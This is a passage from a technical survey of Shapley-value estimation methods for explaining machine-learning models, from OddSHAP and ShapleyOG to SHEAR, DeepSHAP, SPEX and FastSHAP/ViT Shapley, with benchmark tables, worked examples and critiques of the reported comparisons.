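| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
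| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 1,440 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Vision transformer | 16 | 1,705 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Real estate | 15 | 1,722 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| NHANES health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
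| Communities and Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | – | 0.56 | 0.13 |

OddSHAP outperforms RegressionMSR by a factor of 4 to 71 on the tree ensembles but is slightly behind it on both neural networks. Another result from the same tests also suggests that the two kinds of model differ. A fixed sampling design that assumes no interactions among five or more features beat OddSHAP on most of the tree ensembles but did worse than permutation sampling on the two neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions of this size are negligible in the trees but substantial in the networks.

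Nearly all the large tests use tree models, because measuring error requires exact Shapley values, and beyond about 20 features these are available only for models with special structure. In the OddSHAP and RegressionMSR studies, every explained model with 30 or more features was a tree ensemble. Both methods also fit tree-based approximations, which probably makes them look more accurate in these tests than they would be on other models. Nobody has shown how much computation either method would save on a vision transformer with 196 patches.

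### Using earlier evaluations to choose the next ones

All the estimators so far fix their sampling probabilities before running the model. Three methods from 2026 use the first results to guide how they allocate the rest of the sampling budget.

The most modest change is EASE, which Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. They showed that many existing estimators have the same leading error term. For one feature and m evaluations it is

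(1/m) · variance of [ c(S)/q(S) · (v(S) − f(S)) ]

where c(S) is the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula, q(S) is the probability of drawing S, and f is an approximation of v. In RegressionMSR, f is the fitted model. In KernelSHAP it is the best additive rule, even though the algorithm never mentions an approximation. Besides improving f, then, one can reduce the error by drawing more often from the coalitions where f fits badly.

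EASE uses a fifth of the budget on a pilot sample and fits a simple f to it. It then checks which coalition sizes have the largest remaining errors and draws more coalitions of those sizes. Finally, it refits f and corrects it by sampling, much as RegressionMSR does.

Liu and colleagues tested EASE on six problems with 16 to 101 players, using up to 200 evaluations per player. The players were features in four problems and sources of training data in the other two. EASE had the lowest error over most of the budget range. Its advantage was clear for a vision transformer with 16 patches and for the two training-data problems, but small for three tabular datasets, where RegressionMSR's error was close. On those datasets, a simple f already explained most of v, so choosing sizes better could reduce the error only slightly. EASE's extra computation took modest time compared with the evaluations.

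EASE still treats all coalitions of the same size alike. For the loan applicant, {income, postcode} and {repayment history, postcode} would be equally likely to be drawn even after several evaluations had shown that the postcode changes nothing. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) models v with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every coalition and how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that coalitions containing similar features have similar values, and it learns separately for each feature how much including or excluding it matters. Once it has learned that the postcode hardly matters, evaluating a coalition both with and without the postcode adds almost no information.

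At each step, ShaplEIG evaluates the coalition with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the Shapley values. This expected reduction has an exact formula because the Shapley values are weighted sums of the values of v. A coalition's value can be very uncertain but have little effect on the attributions, and a variant that picked the coalition with the most uncertain value often did worse than random choice.

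Rundel and colleagues compared ShaplEIG with KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and RegressionMSR on 15 problems with 8 to 101 players and up to 512 evaluations. ShaplEIG was the most accurate overall, and rivals that overtook it did so only briefly and by small margins. But refitting the Gaussian process took up to about 2 minutes per step on problems with up to 16 players, and up to 25 minutes on those with about 100. That delay is tolerable when each evaluation requires retraining a model, as it did in nine of the 15 problems, but makes little sense for explaining a single prediction.

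*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), a successor to ShaplEIG, removes most of this overhead. It applies the Gaussian process only to the odd part of v, which halves the number of data points. It picks coalitions in complementary pairs and refits only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two. Between refits it updates its earlier calculations instead of repeating them. For Communities and Crime with 2,048 evaluations, the overhead fell from 18 hours to less than a minute. Across 15 problems, ShapleyOG was 233 to 1,634 times faster than ShaplEIG, and its error was on average only 3% higher.

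The same study contains the broadest recent comparison of estimators. It covers 15 explanation problems with 13 to 111 features, using 30 random seeds for each and budgets from 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The explained models include vision and language networks, a network pre-trained for tabular data, and tree ensembles. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget, followed by OddSHAP, and in the best case it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with half as many evaluations. The comparison did not include EASE. The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Witter co-wrote the Leverage SHAP, RegressionMSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG papers, and each reported that its own method did best on most tests.

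### When the overhead outweighs the savings

An adaptive method saves time only if the evaluations it avoids would have taken longer than the calculations it adds. The table compares ShapleyOG's approximate overhead on the larger problems with the time that the evaluations themselves take, one after another:

| Budget | Overhead | Evaluations at 0.01 s | At 0.1 s | At 1 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
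| 2,048 | about a minute | 20 seconds | 3.4 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 4,096 | a few minutes | 41 seconds | 6.8 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 8,192 | about 15 minutes | 82 seconds | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours |

When each evaluation took 0.01 seconds, the overhead made up most of the running time, and OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner. When each took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total time.

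Evaluating many networks takes too little time to reach that threshold. In the KernelSHAP runs that Covert, Kim and Lee timed on a vision transformer, an evaluation took about 0.006 seconds. Graphics processors can process many hidden-patch versions of an image at once, which reduces the time per evaluation, whereas ShapleyOG has to choose its pairs one after another. ShapleyOG compares better for very large models and when the value function is slow to compute. With random replacement and 100 background rows, a network that takes 0.006 seconds per run takes 0.6 seconds per evaluation.

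OddSHAP fits more coefficients as the budget rises, so the time for its regression grows with the cube of the budget. Going from 10,000 to 300,000 evaluations would multiply that time by 27,000. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of groups at large budgets. In their tests, adding groups reduced the error at first but increased it once the regression began to fit noise.

Small budgets favour simple methods. Below ten evaluations per feature (1,960 evaluations for 196 patches), OddSHAP skips its regression and returns the Shapley values of its tree ensemble. These values have no guarantee of convergence, and in the tests they were about as accurate as those from RegressionMSR or Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP is a reasonable choice in this range because it is nearly as simple as KernelSHAP and has a proven bound.

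Simpler estimators also do better on some small problems with ample budgets. On a forest-fire dataset with 13 features, ShapleyOG's average rank was between 3.1 and 3.4 at every budget, although it almost always ranked first on the problems with 64 or more features. At least one other estimator also did better on average for a language model with 14 words. Rundel and colleagues don't know which properties of these problems are responsible. With 13 features there are only 8,192 coalitions, so anyone who can run a few thousand evaluations can usually run all of them and doesn't need an estimator.

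All of these methods use only the network's outputs. When its gradients are also available, they can help choose coalitions, as in a method called SHEAR.

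## Choosing coalitions from the network's gradients and structure

The loan applicant's postcode doesn't interact with any other feature. If it stays hidden throughout, the game shrinks from eight coalitions to four, and income still gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Hiding repayment history throughout also leaves four coalitions, but income then adds 4 every time, so it gets only 4. We can therefore leave a feature out of another feature's calculation without changing the result, provided the two don't interact.

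An estimator that uses only the network's outputs has to run evaluations to find which features interact. The network's gradients, its layers and the layout of its input already contain some of that information. Several methods use it, but most of them depend on an assumption about the network or the data. When that assumption is false, running more evaluations often doesn't remove the error.

### SHEAR: keeping the features that interact

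How much does feature i's Shapley value change if feature j stays hidden? Take a random order of all the features. If j comes after i, removing j doesn't affect i's credit. If j comes before i, the credit loses the interaction between them:

I(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

Here S is the set of other features that came before i. Since j comes before i in half of all orders, the change is half of a weighted average of I(S). For income and repayment history, I(S) is always 4, which explains the loss of 2 points.

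Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection*, turn this into a rule for networks with gradients, which they call the Shapley chain rule. They hide a feature by setting it to a reference value x̄, usually its mean. For a smooth network, I(S) is then roughly (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) times the cross-gradient ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how the output's sensitivity to one feature changes with the other. Ignoring higher-order terms, this gives a bound:

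|change in φᵢ| ≤ ½ · |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| · |xⱼ − x̄ⱼ| · max |∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|

The maximum runs over all ways of hiding the other features. When several features stay hidden, their bounds add up.

Finding that maximum would take a search over coalitions, so their method, SHEAR, computes the cross-gradients only at the complete input. With N evaluations for feature i, it works as follows:

1. Score every other feature j by |xᵢ − x̄ᵢ| · |xⱼ − x̄ⱼ| · |cross-gradient|.
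2. Keep the log₂(N/2) features with the highest scores, the "cooperators". They form N/2 coalitions.
3. Evaluate the network on each of these coalitions with and without i.
4. Average the N/2 differences, using the Shapley weights for a game that contains only i and its cooperators. With c cooperators, the weight of coalition S is 1 / [(c + 1) · C(c, |S|)].

In the loan game, N = 4 allows one cooperator. For income, that cooperator is repayment history, and four evaluations give the exact value of 6.

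The features that are not cooperators still need to be shown or hidden. SHEAR shows a random set of them with each coalition and uses complementary sets for complementary coalitions. Wang and colleagues give an example with six features, in which i is feature 1, N is 8 and the cooperators are features 2 and 3:

| Cooperators shown | Others shown | Difference | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5 | v({1, 5}) − v({5}) | 1/3 |
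| 2 | 5, 6 | v({1, 2, 5, 6}) − v({2, 5, 6}) | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | v({1, 3, 4}) − v({3, 4}) | 1/6 |
| 2, 3 | 4, 6 | v({1, 2, 3, 4, 6}) − v({2, 3, 4, 6}) | 1/3 |

The first and last rows complement each other, as do the middle two, so each of features 2 to 6 appears in rows whose weights add up to 1/2. As in paired sampling, feature 1 gets exactly half of its interaction with any single other feature, whichever cooperators SHEAR picked. The choice of cooperators can only matter for interactions among three or more features, which the cross-gradient of a pair doesn't measure directly.

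The choice of cooperators nevertheless seems to matter a good deal. With N = 16, SHEAR did considerably worse on all four accuracy measures when Wang and colleagues removed this selection. They found that the complementary sets also helped, but credit most of the improvement to the selection. Features that interact strongly in pairs probably tend to interact in larger groups too.

### How SHEAR compares with samplers

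Wang and colleagues tested SHEAR on neural networks for three tabular datasets: Census Income (13 features), German Credit (16) and Criteo (advertising clicks, 38 or 39). They compared it with five other methods: KernelSHAP, two variants of KernelSHAP (one with paired sampling), and permutation sampling with and without complementary coalitions. They used four measures. Two were based on reference Shapley values: the absolute error of the estimates, and the accuracy of their ranking, with more weight on the top ranks. The other two, faithfulness and monotonicity, used only the model. Faithfulness was the correlation between the scores and the drop in output when each feature alone was hidden. For monotonicity, features were added in ranked order, and the measure was how often each one raised the output by at least as much as the next.

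With the same number of evaluations, SHEAR did best on all four measures and all three datasets. It also produced the most explanations per second at a given ranking accuracy, even counting the time spent computing the gradients.

N is the budget per feature, so with N = 16, one census explanation takes 13 × 16 = 208 evaluations. KernelSHAP needs only one set of coalitions for all features, so to equalise the totals, Wang and colleagues ran it 13 times with 16 coalitions each and averaged the results. But 16 coalitions barely determine 13 attributions, and the average of 13 poor fits is worse than one regression on all 208 coalitions. They justify the choice by the memory and computation a larger regression needs, which is hard to accept for a table of 208 rows and 13 columns. The comparison probably makes the KernelSHAP variants look worse than they are, so the results against permutation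 sampling are more informative.

The Criteo errors are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues report computing the reference values by brute force, but 38 features form 2.7 × 10¹¹ coalitions. At a million evaluations per second, a single input would take three days, and the test set has 10,000 inputs.

SHEAR has not been shown to work on anything larger, and each extra cooperator doubles N. For an image with 196 patches, nine cooperators per patch would take N = 1,024 evaluations per patch, or about 200,000 in total. That is not far below the 300,000 at which KernelSHAP's estimates began to settle on such images. The tests also predate Leverage SHAP and the estimators that followed it.

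Cross-gradients can mislead in the many networks built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The raw output of such a network is piecewise linear, so its cross-gradients are 0 almost everywhere, even between features that interact strongly. Converting the output of a two-class network to a probability makes the cross-gradients non-zero, but the scores then only reflect how strongly each feature affects the output by itself. SHEAR's selection method therefore makes more sense for networks with smooth units.

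### Sending all coalitions through the network at once

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, avoid choosing coalitions altogether. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), starts from the fact that the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. A feature's value is therefore the average, over all sizes k from 0 to d − 1, of

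E[output for i and k random other features] − E[output for k random other features]

DASP estimates these expectations by sending a probability distribution through the network instead of sampling coalitions. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, to which hidden features contribute 0. If k of the n features are shown at random, the sum is approximately normal, with mean kμ and variance kσ²(n − k)/(n − 1), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the n weighted inputs. Each later layer uses a formula to convert the mean and variance it receives into new ones. The mean at the output is the estimated expectation.

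A unit's mean input is not enough to determine its mean output. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −1 for half of the coalitions and +1 for the other half. Its mean input is 0, and ReLU(0) = 0, but its mean output is 0.5. DASP's normal approximation, with the same mean and variance, gives 0.40, which is much closer but still wrong. DASP also treats the units of a layer as independent, although hiding one feature affects many of them together. Neither error shrinks with more computation, so DASP, unlike a sampler, is not guaranteed to reach the exact values.

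In return, it needs only about d² evaluations, or Kd if it uses K evenly spaced coalition sizes instead of all sizes. Ancona and colleagues tested it on a network that rates Parkinson's disease from 18 features, one that finds patterns in DNA sequences of 200 letters, and one that classifies handwritten digits of 784 pixels. The Parkinson's network had few enough features to compute exact Shapley values. For the digits, they sampled until the values settled, which took about four hours for 50 images.

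On all three, DASP came closer to the reference values than Integrated Gradients and other fast methods, even with few coalition sizes. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP needed many more evaluations to get as close. This comparison counted each DASP evaluation twice, since the network must propagate a variance as well as a mean. The main practical obstacle is that every type of layer needs its own formulas. The method covered fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and pooling layers, but not recurrent networks.

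### Passing credit back through the layers

DeepSHAP is faster still, because it needs only a forward and a backward pass for each baseline. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, then distributes the difference between the two outputs backwards, one layer at a time. At a weighted sum, each input gets credit in proportion to its weight times its change from the baseline. At a non-linear unit, the rescale rule passes all of the unit's credit back to the sum that feeds it. The credit therefore adds up to the full difference at every layer, so DeepSHAP satisfies efficiency.

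But the individual scores can be wrong. Suppose a ReLU unit in the lender's network receives 2 from a good income, 1 from a good repayment history and a constant −2. It outputs 1 if both features are shown and 0 otherwise, so their Shapley values are 1/2 each. The rescale rule divides the credit 2 to 1, giving income 2/3 and repayment history 1/3, because it treats the unit as a straight line between the baseline and the input. The rule is guaranteed to be exact only when every step is linear. Computing exact Shapley values within each layer wouldn't solve the problem because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, Shapley values don't in general obey a chain rule across layers.

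*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) extended the method to chains of models that can include tree ensembles. It also replaced the original's single average baseline with an average over many baselines, which corresponds to random replacement. One test simulated a bank whose model uses a fraud score and a credit score from two other companies. The bank sends each company the attribution for that company's score, and the company divides it among the original features. This way nobody has to reveal a model, whereas a sampler would need access to all three.

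DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling in this test. Replacing the five features DeepSHAP ranked highest with baseline values changed the output about as much as replacing the top five from the best rival method. On a digit classifier that combined a neural network with trees, DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than samplers that used 100,000 samples each.

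These tests measured changes in output rather than distance from the Shapley values. The DASP experiments provide some evidence about that distance, since DeepSHAP with a single all-zero baseline is the same as DeepLIFT with the rescale rule, one of the fast methods that DASP beat. Two networks that compute the same function can get different DeepSHAP scores if their layers differ. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend the method for debugging and for finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest using an interpretable model or a method that has guarantees and is run to completion.

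### Neighbouring words and pixels

The input can also show which coalitions matter. In a sentence, a word tends to interact most with the words next to it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, propose two methods based on this idea:

- L-Shapley computes a word's Shapley value as if only the word and its k nearest neighbours on each side existed. Adjacent words share many coalitions, so a text of d words takes about 2²ᵏ · d evaluations, or 4d for k = 1.
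- C-Shapley uses only unbroken runs of words. To score "not" in "It is not heartwarming", it would evaluate "not heartwarming" but never "It not heartwarming", which hardly occurs in real text. The number of evaluations grows with k²d instead of exponentially in k.

The error bounds for L-Shapley and C-Shapley assume that a word is almost independent of more distant words once some of its neighbours are known, whether or not the model's prediction is also known. If ε is the largest remaining dependence, the error averaged over inputs is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and, under a somewhat stronger condition, 6ε for C-Shapley. The error on a single text can be larger. The bounds apply only to scores computed from conditional expectations, whereas the experiments replaced hidden words with padding.

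The experiments allowed four evaluations per feature, enough for L-Shapley to consider one neighbour on each side and for a regression version of C-Shapley to consider runs of up to four words. The test measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell when the top-ranked words were masked. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both methods beat KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and LIME, another regression method, on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, where the model was a recurrent network, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and L-Shapley did poorly, probably because this network responds to longer phrases. C-Shapley also did best on small images, using squares of up to 4 × 4 pixels.

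Samplers are very noisy at four evaluations per feature, so the results provide little evidence about larger budgets. Both methods also miss any interaction between distant parts of the input, such as when a language model has to combine two sentences from different articles to answer a question.

### Sparse interactions in language models

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter but allows them to occur anywhere in the text. In one of its examples, the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words one at a time give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the words are positive only as a pair.

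SPEX writes v as a sum of terms that equal +1 or −1, one for each group of features, as OddSHAP does. The loan game has eight possible groups, but only four have non-zero coefficients: 4 for the empty group, −3 for income, −2 for repayment history and 1 for the pair. With F(T) as the coefficient of group T, the Shapley values follow directly:

φᵢ = −2 · Σ F(T)/|T|, summed over the groups of odd size that contain i

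For income this gives −2 × (−3) = 6. In a long text, almost all of the 2ᵈ coefficients are close to 0, and it is hard to find the few large ones.

For this, SPEX uses a technique from error-correcting codes. It designs the coalitions so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins, and it computes the total in each bin from the model's outputs. Ideally, a bin contains only one large coefficient. SPEX then alters the coalitions in a known way and checks whether the bin's total changes sign, which depends on the features in that coefficient's group. A series of these checks identifies the group even if the outputs are noisy.

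The number of model evaluations SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, from about 20,000 for 100 features to about 30,000 for 1,000. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only around 20 features. SPEX predicted the outputs of language models on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions, but it can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

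Twenty thousand runs of a large language model still take a lot of compute. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by a factor of about ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important interactions tend to be nested, meaning that if a group of three words matters, the pairs within it usually matter too. In two tasks, when they removed one feature from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees learn this pattern well because they build up interactions one feature at a time.

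ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits boosted trees to the outputs and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. Running time fell less than the number of model evaluations did, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX for a small language model and five times faster for CLIP, a larger model that matches images with text. The trees did poorly in simulations where the interactions were sparse but not nested.

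ProxySPEX also returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), adds RegressionMSR's correction for the difference between the trees and the model. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

The correction reliably improves the scores of single features. For interactions, its noise grows with the number of features and the size of the group, and it can make the estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, whereas ProxySPEX was designed for texts with hundreds of words.

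## Training an explainer on the Shapley objective

All the methods so far compute each explanation from scratch, even when two loan applicants differ only by a few pounds of income. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of the outputs v(S), so if these outputs barely change from one applicant to the other, the Shapley values barely change either. A network trained on many applicants can therefore learn the mapping from inputs to attributions, as it would any other smooth function.

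FastSHAP, the method of Jethani and colleagues, trains the explainer on the regression error, without using any Shapley values. Computing exact Shapley values for thousands of training inputs would require the computation that the explainer is meant to avoid.

### A training step

FastSHAP repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. Draw an input from the training data, one of the model's output classes, and a coalition S with probability proportional to the Shapley kernel.
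2. Run the explainer on the complete input to get a predicted attribution for each feature.
3. Shift the predictions so that they add up to v(all) − v(none).
4. Evaluate v(S) and compute the loss [v(S) − v(none) − φ̂(S)]², where φ̂(S) is the sum of the predicted attributions in S.
5. Adjust the explainer's weights slightly to reduce this loss.

Suppose the explainer gives the loan applicant 5.5 for income, 3.5 for repayment history and 1 for the postcode, and the draw is {income, postcode}. The predicted sum is 6.5 but v is 4, so the loss is 6.25 and the update lowers both scores, which moves income further from its exact value of 6. If the draw is {income, repayment history}, the sum is 9 and v is 10, so the update raises both scores. A single update is therefore unreliable, and only the average over many draws leads to the right scores.

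At the exact values, (6, 4, 0), the predicted sum is too high by 2 for {income}, {repayment history}, {income, postcode} and {repayment history, postcode}, and correct for the other two coalitions. Each feature appears in exactly two of those four, so on average the loss pushes all three scores down by the same amount. Step 3 cancels any change that is equal for all features, so the average update leaves the scores unchanged.

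The general proof relies on the loss being an average over inputs and classes. A sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss for each input and class separately, and each minimisation is a constrained regression whose only solution is the Shapley value. The result assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce, so it doesn't guarantee correct Shapley values for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the same loss to agents that learn by trial and error, proves the equivalent result only for states that the agent has some chance of visiting.

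As in the regression, even the exact values (6, 4, 0) leave an error. Their average loss over the six coalitions is 16/6 = 8/3, compared with 10/3 for an even split of 5, 5 and 0. A loss of 10/3 alone could come from a poor explanation of this applicant or a perfect explanation of another applicant whose features interact more strongly.

### Making the updates less noisy

Jethani and colleagues reduce the noise by processing inputs in batches, computing the loss for all classes at once, drawing several coalitions for each input, and pairing each coalition with its complement. For tabular data they used 32 to 64 coalitions per input. Drawing more coalitions generally brought the explainer closer to the reference values on all four of their datasets, and so did pairing.

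Pairing helps here, as it does in KernelSHAP, because only the odd part of v matters. For the pair {income} and {repayment history, postcode}, both sums are too high by 2 at the exact values (6, 4, 0). The first coalition therefore pushes income down, and the second pushes the other two features down equally. Normalisation then cancels the update. An explainer that has reached the exact values stays there with paired draws, while single draws keep moving it away.

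### Forcing the attributions to add up

Step 3, additive efficient normalisation, divides the gap between the required and predicted sums equally among the features. It adds hardly any computation, since v(all) is the prediction and v(none) is the same for every input when a surrogate supplies the values.

Suppose the explainer's raw output for the loan applicant is (5, 3, 0.5). These values add up to 8.5 instead of 10, so normalisation adds 0.5 to each, giving (5.5, 3.5, 1). The total squared error falls from 2.25 to 1.5. Normalisation never increases this error, because it moves the predictions to the nearest point with the correct sum, which the exact values also have. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error falls by the square of the gap between the raw and correct sums, divided by the number of features, which here is 1.5²/3 = 0.75.

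But the individual scores can still be wrong. The postcode has no effect on the prediction, yet its score has risen from 0.5 points to 1, which is a tenth of all the credit.

In theory, one could leave out step 3 during training and normalise only the finished explainer's output. The best unconstrained fit for the loan game was (5.2, 3.2, −0.8), and adding 0.8 to each score gives exactly (6, 4, 0). The same holds for every value function. In practice the timing mattered a good deal, as these average distances from the reference values show:

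| Normalisation | Census (12 features) | Bankruptcy (96 features) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During training and use | 0.0229 | 0.0295 |
| Only during use | 0.0406 | 0.0407 |
| None | 0.0501 | 0.0408 |

The optimum is the same in each case, so normalising during training probably helps by making the updates less noisy. Normalising only at the end hardly helped on the bankruptcy data, where it corrects the sum of the 96 scores but leaves the differences among them unchanged. Jethani and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that penalises the gap, but this generally made the results worse.

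The image experiments did not use normalisation. For a perfectly trained explainer, this omission would shift the scores of all patches in an image by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged, and the image tests used only the ranking.

### Accuracy on tabular data

To measure FastSHAP's estimation error, Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until it converged and used the results as reference values. The explainer was a small network with two or three layers of 128 units. They then counted how many model evaluations each sampler needed to get as close to the reference values as FastSHAP did in one forward pass. The ranges cover the census and bankruptcy data and a dataset of online news articles with 60 features:

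| Sampler | Evaluations needed to match FastSHAP |
| --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orders | 200–500 |

Experiments on a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, compared three value functions, which filled in the hidden features with a surrogate, random replacement or a fixed baseline. With each one, the samplers needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy, so that accuracy doesn't depend on using a surrogate.

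These were the samplers available in 2021. Recent estimators, including OddSHAP from Fumagalli and colleagues, reach a given error with fewer evaluations, so the equivalent budgets would probably be smaller today. The difference may be modest for tables with many features. With 96 features, 500 evaluations are only about five per feature, which is too few for OddSHAP to run its regression.

A user of a sampler can always get a more accurate estimate by running more evaluations. A trained explainer returns the same estimate however long the user waits, and improving it requires more training, more data or a larger network.

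Training an explainer seems to take a manageable amount of data, at least for simple images. Jethani and colleagues trained explainers on subsets of Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested them by including and excluding the image regions they ranked highly. An explainer trained on 10% of the images (roughly 950) was still competitive with other methods, and one trained on 25% was well ahead of most of them.

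### Extending the method to vision transformers

Covert and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to vision transformers and called the method ViT Shapley. They used attention masking to hide patches. In each layer, a transformer updates its representation of a patch with a weighted average of information from all patches, and the softmax function turns raw attention scores into the weights. Attention masking sets the raw scores of hidden patches to a very large negative number, so their weights become zero. Masking in every layer prevents hidden patches from influencing visible ones.

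The classifier still has to handle images with missing patches, which it never saw in training. Its predictions stayed close to those for the full images when fewer than a quarter of the patches were missing, but diverged as more were removed. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy on randomly masked images and used it as the surrogate. Fine-tuning with blacked-out patches worked about as well as with attention masking, so the fine-tuning seems to matter more than how the patches are hidden. A classifier already trained with random masking doesn't need a surrogate.

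The explainer starts as another copy of the surrogate, with an extra attention block and three more layers that return one score per patch and class. It trains on the FastSHAP loss for 100 passes through the data, using 32 coalitions per image in each pass. Starting from the trained network gave a lower loss than starting from random weights, presumably because the explainer can reuse features that already locate objects.

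### What the loss reveals about the error

Covert and colleagues also proved how the loss limits the estimation error. If L is the explainer's average loss and L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, then

average distance from the Shapley values ≤ √( 2 · H(d − 1) · (L − L*) )

where H(d − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1) and the explainer satisfies efficiency. In the loan game, H(2) is 1.5 and L* is 8/3. The normalised output (5.5, 3.5, 1) has a loss of 19/6, which exceeds L* by 0.5. The bound is therefore √(3 × 0.5) ≈ 1.22, and the true distance is √1.5, the same number.

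For a single input, the two sides of the formula are always equal, because every error that leaves the sum unchanged raises the loss by the same multiple of its squared length. The formula becomes an inequality only when averaged over inputs. The right-hand side is then the root-mean-square distance, which exceeds the plain average when some inputs have much larger errors than others.

For 196 patches, H(195) is about 5.85, so the bound is 3.42 · √(L − L*). If the explainer's sum for a coalition typically differs by one percentage point from the sum of the exact Shapley values, the loss exceeds L* by only 0.0001, but the bound on the error is 0.034. An attribution that spreads a probability of 1 evenly over all the patches has a length of 1/14, or 0.071, so the bound allows an error about half as long as that attribution.

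Users can estimate L from held-out images, but computing L* requires the exact Shapley values of those images, which would make the bound unnecessary. L* also varies across models and datasets because it measures how far v departs from an additive rule. Covert and colleagues conclude that the bound is "unappealing as an evaluation metric".

The loss is still useful for comparing explainers of the same model. L* is the same for all of them and cancels out, so an explainer with a lower expected loss has a lower mean squared error. Covert and colleagues chose their design this way from six candidates, whose validation losses ranged from 4.309 to 4.332, a difference of half a percent. These losses alone don't show whether every design was close to perfect, with L* making up nearly all of the loss, or whether they all shared a large error.

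### Results on images

Since the bound can't be computed, the evidence for ViT Shapley comes from experiments. Insertion tests add patches to an empty image from highest score to lowest, while deletion tests remove them from the complete image in the same order. Both tests measure the average probability of the true class across these steps, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion. On MURA, a set of bone X-rays, the tests used only the images that the classifier rated abnormal.

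| Method | ImageNette, insertion | ImageNette, deletion | MURA, insertion | MURA, deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP (passes credit back through layers) | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
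| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

The photographs are so easy to classify that even a random order scores 0.951 on insertion, which leaves little room to tell methods apart. The deletion results are clearer, especially for the X-rays. ViT Shapley also explained the incorrect classes best, with an insertion score of 0.093 compared with 0.023 for RISE, the next best. Most of the other methods did worse here because they give similar explanations for every class.

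These tests somewhat favour ViT Shapley, because the surrogate that scored the partly hidden images also supplied the explainer's training signal. But ViT Shapley still outperformed the other methods when Covert and colleagues measured accuracy with a separately trained classifier.

The explainer's output was compared with reference values on only 100 images because KernelSHAP took so long to converge. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy, or 40,000 with paired sampling. The explainer's advantage is far larger here than on tabular data. With 196 patches, a sampler has many more scores to estimate for each image, while the explainer can use what it learned from thousands of other images.

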